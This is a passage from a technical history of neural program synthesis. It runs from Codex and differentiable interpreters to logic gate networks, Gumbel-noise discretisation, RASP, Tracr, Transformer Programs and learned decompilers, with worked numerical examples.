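Parisotto and colleagues also mention the amount of computation required. Soft machines such as differentiable Forth do waste computation, but researchers later used far more of it to train large language models. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. By that estimate, training the largest Codex model, which had 12 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens of code took about 7 × 10²¹ operations, not counting its earlier training on text.

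The change therefore came from how much the computation achieved, not just how much of it was needed. On the harder tasks in the solver comparison, thousands of runs of gradient descent produced hardly any correct programs. But Chen and colleagues found that Codex's prediction loss fell smoothly as the number of weights N grew, in proportion to N^−0.13, so ten times as many weights reduce the loss by about 26%. Someone deciding whether to pay for a larger model could predict how much it would lower the loss.

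### Explanations that rest on inference

The use of toy tasks doesn't explain the shift in 2016 well. Kant found the neural Turing machine's results elementary, and few people need a network to copy a list or add two numbers. But DeepCoder's problems were toys too, with no more than five function calls, and the Neural Programmer had already been tested on real questions about Wikipedia tables. The range of tasks became a more important difference later. A user can ask Codex for a new kind of program in English, whereas DeepCoder and the differentiable interpreters required someone to design a suitable language first.

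Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, offered a broader explanation in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers often build human knowledge into their systems, which helps at first, but that general methods that can use ever more computation work better in the long run. He identified two such methods, search and learning, and drew examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. On this view, hand-made registers, instruction sets and program sketches gave early progress but limited how far the systems could improve.

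Codex supports the argument in part. Its success came from a general method and a huge amount of code. Its architecture contains nothing specific to programming, and larger versions did better. The version with 300 million weights solved 13.2% of the test problems at the first attempt, and the version with 12 billion solved 28.8%. But the kind of data mattered as much as the size of the model. The version with 300 million weights beat GPT-J, which was 20 times larger but had seen far less code. Chen and colleagues were also surprised to find that starting from GPT-3 made training faster but didn't improve the final result compared with training on code alone.

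Sutton's argument explains the move to large language models better than the move to guided search. RobustFill and DeepCoder depended on hand-made languages at least as much as the differentiable interpreters did, so guided search did not remove human knowledge. The argument also has not been tested directly, since Codex's results can't show what a differentiable interpreter would have achieved with similar resources. A differentiable interpreter might not have been able to use those resources, because it needs inputs with their correct outputs. These are much scarcer than the source code in public repositories, which a language model can learn from as it is.

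Perhaps few users needed the program to be inside a network. Devlin and colleagues come close to saying this when they remark that spreadsheet users want correct entries and don't mind how the system finds them. In their comparison, a program separate from the network served those users better because an ordinary interpreter could run and check it. Programmers need text that they can edit and combine with other code.

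The exceptions are tasks in which a program and a network must be trained together, such as adding handwritten digits when only the sums are known. But in many applications people can label the images and train the network separately. The demand for joint training is unknown, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

### What survived

Soft selection from memory is now widely used. A transformer's attention mechanism works much like the neural Turing machine's lookup by content, but with vectors computed from each token of its text. The idea had more than one origin, since Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention for machine translation in 2014, the same year as neural Turing machines. Attention also avoids the discretisation gap, because its weights stay continuous after training. The transformer makes a hard choice only when it outputs a token, and it is trained to make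 that choice.

Researchers also continued to train networks to carry out algorithms, in a field called neural algorithmic reasoning. Leon (2026) traces its development in *Modular Neural Computer*. *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms* trained graph neural networks, which pass information along the connections of a graph, to reproduce the intermediate states of known algorithms as well as their answers. The CLRS benchmark later provided a common set of tasks, including sorting, searching, and algorithms for graphs, text and geometry. It is named after Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, who wrote a standard textbook on algorithms. A later project, *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, examined whether one network can execute many different algorithms. As with the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, existing algorithms supply the training steps, and what the network learns stays in its weights.

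Leon's own system drops learning altogether. Leon had trained a differentiable neural computer to find the smallest number in a short array, but it did not work reliably on much longer ones. The Modular Neural Computer keeps the external memory and the controller, and a person works out by hand what each part must compute. For the smallest number in an array, it has three small networks, or modules: one for the first item, one for each later item, and one for stopping. The second module uses the formula

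min(x, y) = (x + y − |x − y|) / 2,

which a small network with fixed weights can compute exactly. For the array 7, 4, 9, the computation goes as follows:

1. The index is 1, so the first module copies 7 into the result cell and raises the index to 2.
2. The second module computes (7 + 4 − 3)/2 = 4, stores it and raises the index to 3.
3. The same module computes (4 + 9 − 5)/2 = 4 and raises the index to 4.
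4. The index is now greater than the length of the array, so the third module ends the run.

All three modules run at every step, but the controller sends a 1 to one of them and a 0 to the others. A module that receives a 0 outputs only zeros, so the system can add the outputs. Reading from memory still uses a softmax, with a temperature of 0.0001, which puts nearly all the weight on one cell. The choices are therefore hard from the start, and the same modules work for any array that fits in memory. Leon also built versions that sort an array and that run A*, a method for finding shortest paths, on one fixed problem. These networks execute an algorithm that a person already knew, as the compiled programs of Bunel and colleagues do before training.

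Language models write new programs that people can read, check and, in favourable cases, prove correct, but the procedure that turns a request into code is spread over billions of weights and remains hidden. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of program synthesis, notes that the neural parts of such systems are still largely opaque and that it is often hard to understand why they produced a particular program. The Neural Programmer had the same limitation on a much smaller scale.

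## Networks trained to be converted into gates or code, 2022 to 2026

From 2022, several groups returned to the soft choice among named operations. They dropped the program counter, the jump instructions and the pointers into memory that had made differentiable interpreters hard to train. Their networks have a fixed number of layers, and each layer runs once, so training doesn't have to discover a loop. After training, the researchers convert the network into logic gates or Python code.

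### A choice among 16 gates

A logic gate with two inputs outputs 0 or 1 for each of the four possible pairs of input bits, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. They include AND, OR and XOR, as well as gates that ignore one input or always give the same output. In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022), Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues trained image classifiers made entirely of such gates.

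Each unit takes its two inputs from the layer before it. The connections are random, and training never changes them, so a unit only has to learn which gate to be. It keeps 16 scores, and a softmax turns them into weights p₁ to p₁₆. For inputs a and b between 0 and 1, the unit outputs

Σ pᵢ · fᵢ(a, b),

where fᵢ is a smooth version of gate i. *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) gives a · b for AND and a + b − a · b for OR. XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. Each formula is the probability that the gate outputs 1 if its inputs are independent and equal 1 with probabilities a and b. This is the same approximation that Gaunt and colleagues used.

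The last layer has one group of units for each image class. The network adds up the outputs in each group and predicts the class with the highest total. After training, every unit keeps only its most probable gate. Processors execute logic gates very quickly, and Petersen and colleagues report that their networks classify more than a million images of handwritten digits per second on a single processor core.

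### Why this worked when the full adder failed

In the solver comparison of 2016, gradient descent almost never found a full adder. It had to choose every gate's connections as well as its type, and it had no spare gates. A typical logic gate network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 12 layers of 256,000 units, or about three million gates. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible gate assignments at about 10^3,699,056. The full adder had about 10¹³ possible circuits, so the size of the search space does not explain why gradient descent did worse on the adder.

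Fixed wiring and spare units both plausibly help. A unit with fixed connections makes one choice instead of three, and spare units can compensate for one that gets stuck on a useless gate. The tasks also differ in how much error they allow. A full adder must be right on all eight possible inputs, but one wrong gate hardly changes the totals of a classifier with 25,600 units per class. The networks of Yousefi and colleagues classify only about 57% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. No experiment has separated these factors. Learned wiring can also work. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes a 2024 design by Yue and Jha that learns its connections along with its gates.

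These networks are not decompilable because nobody can read three million randomly connected gates as a program, even though each gate in the finished circuit is easy to follow on its own.

### How one unit changes when it becomes discrete

A single unit is enough to produce a discretisation gap. Suppose its weights are 0.4 on AND, 0.3 on OR and 0.3 on XOR:

| Inputs | AND | OR | XOR | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
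| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |

The mixture behaves most like OR, since rounding its outputs gives 0, 1, 1, 1. But AND has the largest weight, so discretisation turns the unit into an AND gate, which outputs 0 where the mixture had output 0.6. Later units were trained on the 0.6, so the error can spread through all the layers that follow.

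On CIFAR-10, Yousefi and colleagues found that discretisation reduced accuracy by about 3%, and that the drop was larger in deeper networks. In nearly half of the units, most of them in the early layers, the weights were still about as evenly spread as before training.

### Gumbel noise and the straight-through estimator

Yousefi and colleagues changed the training so that the network works with single gates from the start. They used two techniques that other researchers had developed.

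The first is Gumbel noise, a way to turn a random draw into a comparison of scores. For each gate i, the computer draws a number uᵢ evenly between 0 and 1 and computes

gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ).

It then picks the gate with the largest log pᵢ + gᵢ, which selects each gate with probability exactly pᵢ. Suppose AND has probability 0.8 and OR has 0.2. Their logarithms are −0.22 and −1.61. If the random draws are 0.5 for AND and 0.9 for OR, the noise is 0.37 and 2.25. The totals are then 0.14 and 0.64, so the unit acts as OR. Over many draws, it acts as OR 20% of the time.

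Picking the largest total is still a hard choice, so there is also a soft version that puts the totals through a softmax with temperature τ.

With the straight-through estimator, each unit applies only its selected gate when the network computes its output, but backpropagation computes the gradient as if the unit had output the soft mixture. The true gradient of the hard network would be zero almost everywhere. The substitute still indicates which gates would have improved the output, and the loss is now measured on a network that makes hard choices, as the final circuit will.

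With both techniques, the gap on CIFAR-10 shrank by 98%, and no units remained undecided. Training needed 4.75 times fewer steps to match the best discrete accuracy of the older method. Each step took about 5% longer, so training was about 4.5 times faster overall. The older method was still improving when the 48-hour limit ran out.

Yousefi and colleagues also found that the noise alone, without the straight-through estimator, reduced the gap and sped up training. Adding the estimator reduced the gap further but slowed training slightly. At a temperature of τ = 0.25, the network came within one percentage point of its best accuracy after 440,000 steps, compared with 918,000 at τ = 1. At τ = 2, its final accuracy was only 48%.

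They explain the effect of the noise by a formula for the average loss under noise:

loss without noise + (π² / 12τ²) · (total curvature of the loss) + smaller terms.

Here the curvature measures how sharply the loss bends when the scores change. Minimising the sum favours flat regions, where rounding the weights should do little damage. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the remaining terms shrink in proportion to 1/τ³ and so are reliably small only at high temperatures, whereas the best results came at low ones. Yousefi and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis rests on simplifications and that they tested mainly on CIFAR-10. The older method already had a small gap on simpler image sets.

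### A small gap and a poor circuit

A network that performs equally badly before and after discretisation has no discretisation gap. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) therefore compares the final circuit with the best circuit that the same units could form. The difference between their losses depends partly on the discretisation gap, but also on how well training worked and how the best soft network compares with the best discrete one.

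Gerlach proves that discretisation can fail even when every unit puts nearly all its weight on one gate, a case researchers had often assumed was safe. Suppose the outputs of 1,000 units should add up to 10, and each unit puts 99% of its weight on the gate that always outputs 0 and 1% on the gate that always outputs 1. Before discretisation, the total is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, which is correct. Afterwards, every unit outputs 0, so the total is 0, although a circuit with ten units set to 1 would be exactly right. With 10,000 units that each put only 0.1% of their weight on the gate that outputs 1, the total still falls from 10 to 0.

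The case is artificial, and Gerlach does not claim that trained networks look like this. The case relies on averaging, like many false fits in earlier soft models. Training with Gumbel noise would reveal the problem, because the total in each random draw would typically differ from 10 by about 3, so the loss would not be zero.

Gerlach also looked for a better rule than keeping the most probable gate. Backpropagation already computes how the loss responds to a small change in each unit's output. Multiplying this slope by the change a gate would cause in the output gives an estimate of that gate's effect on the loss, with almost no extra computation. Choosing the gate with the best estimate worked badly because it tended to select gates that change the output a lot, and the slope gives accurate estimates only for small changes. The estimate was much more accurate for the most probable gate,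 which usually changes the output very little.

So Gerlach kept the usual choice of gate and used the estimate to decide when to fix that choice during training. The table shows the final circuits' accuracy on CIFAR-10 for four networks.

| Network | Discretised after training | All units fixed at one set step | Units fixed one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact-S | 64.6% | 66.4% | 66.3% |
| Compact-M | 67.7% | 69.3% | 69.3% |
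| TreeLogicNet-S | 59.3% | 60.5% | 60.8% |
| TreeLogicNet-M | 70.5% | 71.2% | 71.3% |

Fixing gates before the end of training helped every network, but a careful schedule was hardly better than fixing them all at once. Gerlach concludes that using discrete gates during training matters more than the exact timing. The best choice of gates remains an open problem.

### RASP and Tracr

It is hard for people to recognise what a circuit does from its individual gates, because each gate is too small. RASP is a language with larger building blocks. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who had earlier extracted automata from recurrent networks, published it in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. A transformer keeps a vector for each input token. Attention moves information between positions, and feed-forward layers then process each position separately.

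RASP has matching instructions. "Select" marks the pairs of positions that meet a condition, and "aggregate" averages the values at the marked positions. Other operations apply the same formula at every position.

Sorting the distinct numbers 7, 2, 5 takes two rounds of selection. For each number, the first round marks all the smaller numbers. Counting the marks gives 2, 0 and 1, which are the numbers' sorted positions, counting from 0. The second round matches each position with the number that belongs there, which gives 2, 5, 7. The program needs no loop because it processes all positions at once.

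*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler translates each operation into an attention or feed-forward block with hand-designed weights, gives each variable its own part of the vector, and stacks the blocks in a suitable order. Bunel and colleagues had compiled programs for a register machine in a similar way, as starting points for training. Lindner and colleagues instead wanted to give researchers networks whose workings are known in advance, because researchers who try to explain a network usually can't check their explanation.

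### Transformer Programs

Friedman and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from transformer to code. Their Transformer Programs are transformers whose parts can only perform operations that translate directly into code similar to RASP.

The vector at each position holds a list of named variables, at first only the token and its position. An attention head uses one variable to search with, one to search in and one to copy. Its matching rule assigns one value of the second variable to each value of the first. These choices are all one-hot, meaning exactly one option has weight 1. With m variables of k values each, a head has m³ · kᵏ possible settings. For two variables with eight values each, that is about 134 million.

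The head copies the value from the nearest matching position, or from the start of the sequence if nothing matches, and stores it as a new variable. Another type of head counts the matches. Each feed-forward layer is a small neural network that reads two variables. If both variables can take k values, a lookup table with k² rows describes the network completely.

One of their examples uses two heads. The input alternates letters and numbers, such as a, 1, b, 2, a, and the program must output the number that followed the last letter earlier on:

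1. At every position, the first head copies the token from the position before. The position of the 1 now also holds an "a".
2. At the last position, the second head searches for a place where this new variable equals the current token, "a". It finds the position of the 1 and copies the 1.

Friedman and colleagues did not program these rules. Training found them, and the program made no errors on the test data.

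During training, the model draws each choice using Gumbel noise and a softmax whose temperature gradually falls. The final classifier stays continuous even in the printed Python code. It gives every value of every variable a decimal weight for each possible answer, and outputs the answer with the highest total.

The best programs predicted more than 99% of output tokens correctly on five of seven small tasks, 98.4% on a sixth, and 75.7% on the seventh, which required listing the tokens in order of frequency.

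### Comparison with the interpreters of 2016

| | Interpreters of 2016 | Transformer Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a run | Often dozens of steps | A few layers |
| What runs next | Learned, through jumps or a program counter | Fixed order of layers |
| Repetition | Learned loops | None, but each rule runs at all positions |
| Work per step | One instruction | Up to 16 heads and 8 lookup tables |
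| Storage | Registers and memory cells that can change | A new variable for each result |
| Answer | Whatever the program computes | A weighted vote among the variables |
| Training data | Often 5 to 16 examples | Thousands of examples |

The shorter run probably makes training easier, since long runs made training unstable in differentiable Forth. The fixed order should also help, because no uncertain program counter can blur later steps.

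The evidence on storage is weaker, since Feser and colleagues had mixed results with separate registers. The many parallel heads resemble the extra gates that helped gradient descent build a NAND circuit. Friedman and colleagues' best sorting program has three layers of eight heads, while RASP needs only two layers with one head each. Training therefore uses the additional heads, though this doesn't show that it needs them.

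This comparison does not test the effects of the larger datasets, the random sampling and the weighted vote. To measure them, someone would have to train one of the 2016 machines with the same data and noise, or remove these features from Transformer Programs one at a time.

Without loops, these programs also cannot generalise to inputs longer than those in training. In the printed code, "copy the previous token" is a list of cases in which position 2 reads position 1, position 3 reads position 2, and so on up to the longest training input. If training stopped at length 16, the program has no rule for position 50.

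The design also did not make training reliable. For many tasks, training failed to find a perfect Transformer Program that Friedman and colleagues could write by hand. Ordinary transformers did better on most tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting.

### Checking the programs

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained 2,160 Transformer Programs on nine tasks and counted an answer as correct only if every token was right. For the best programs, this changed some results drastically:

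| Task | Correct tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Order by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Addition | 75.1% | 2.7% |
| Addition with position hints | 91.5% | 39.7% |

One program had to state how often each number occurs in the input. It was right on the entire test set, but a constraint solver then found that it failed on seven 4s in a row. Lee and colleagues could find the cause because they could read the code. It counted seven correctly, but the training data contained no answer of 7, so the classifier could not output 7 and output 6 instead. They added examples with large counts and trained five new models, all of which were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven numbers.

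The programs could still be hard to read, however. Those for ordering by frequency have more than 2,000 lines of Python and 96 learned components. Lee and colleagues traced one error in which the program correctly counted four 4s, but the classifier's weights for that count led it to repeat the 4. They could explain individual mistakes this way, but they never worked out the program's full method. The continuous classifier may help training, but it makes the contribution of the discrete parts harder to see.

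They also measured large discretisation gaps. Partway through training, a soft model for addition answered 90.5% of test problems correctly, but the Python program extracted from it at that point answered only 14.2% correctly. Further training with a falling temperature did not preserve the soft result, and the run ended at 56.1%. On a task about numbers that occur equally often, five soft models all exceeded 99.8%, but only one kept a perfect score to the end, and the worst fell to 32%. Lowering the temperature changes the values that later layers receive, and those layers may no longer work with them.

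With better training data, the best addition program reached 76.3%. In Lee and colleagues' handwritten solution, a carry may have to pass through one layer per digit, so adding n-digit numbers takes n + 2 layers, and a fixed number of layers limits how long the numbers can be.

### Discrete routes with continuous arithmetic

Adaptive Transformer Programs, introduced in 2025, change the architecture by modifying how attention works and how the model moves from soft to hard choices. When Lee and colleagues added their own implementation of these changes to their models for ordering by frequency, the average share of correct tokens fell from 81.8% to 65.0%, though this result is for a single task.

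*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) makes only part of the network discrete. In its Discrete Transformer, each variable is an ordinary decimal number. Attention heads learn to copy a number from a single position, and small neural networks with two inputs do the arithmetic. As the temperature falls, the choices of where to copy from and which variables to read become discrete, while the arithmetic stays continuous.

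To extract the code, a program tests whether each head always looks back by a fixed distance, or always picks the largest or smallest of the last few numbers. A genetic search looks for a short formula that reproduces each small network's outputs. The pieces are then joined into Python code, and algebra software simplifies the result.

One task was to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits x and y is 1. The raw code contained constants such as −0.41 and 3.57, but it simplified to

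x + y − 2xy,

which is also the soft version of XOR in logic gate networks. For the larger of two numbers, the code simplified to y plus the difference x − y whenever that difference is positive. When Zhang and colleagues removed the arithmetic networks and trained the model again, it solved this task by having a head copy the larger number.

The programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole numbers. MIPS, an earlier method that extracts code from recurrent networks, had solved 21 of them. The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks that MIPS does not apply to because they use decimal numbers, such as calculating the height of a falling object. But the Discrete Transformer's code comes from tests and fitted formulas, so unlike the Python version of a Transformer Program, it isn't guaranteed to match the network on every input. The tasks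 were small, and Zhang and colleagues note that rules combining information from many positions may need more layers as the input grows.

### Learned decompilers

Instead of designing a special architecture, researchers can train a second network to translate the first network's weights into code. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled each into a transformer with Tracr, and trained a larger transformer to recover the program from the weights. DeepCoder's network had also learned from randomly generated programs.

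The decompiler exactly reproduced 26% of 1,000 new programs. In total, 73% of its outputs behaved like the original program, including some that used a different but equivalent operation.

These results come from compiled weights, which are mostly zeros and have a clear structure. Thurnherr and Riesen did not test their decompiler on weights produced by gradient descent, which are dense and lack such structure. The decompiler also had about a thousand times as many weights as the transformers it could decompile, a ratio that would rule out its use on large models. A person could need several minutes to understand even a correct output of 5 to 12 lines of RASP.
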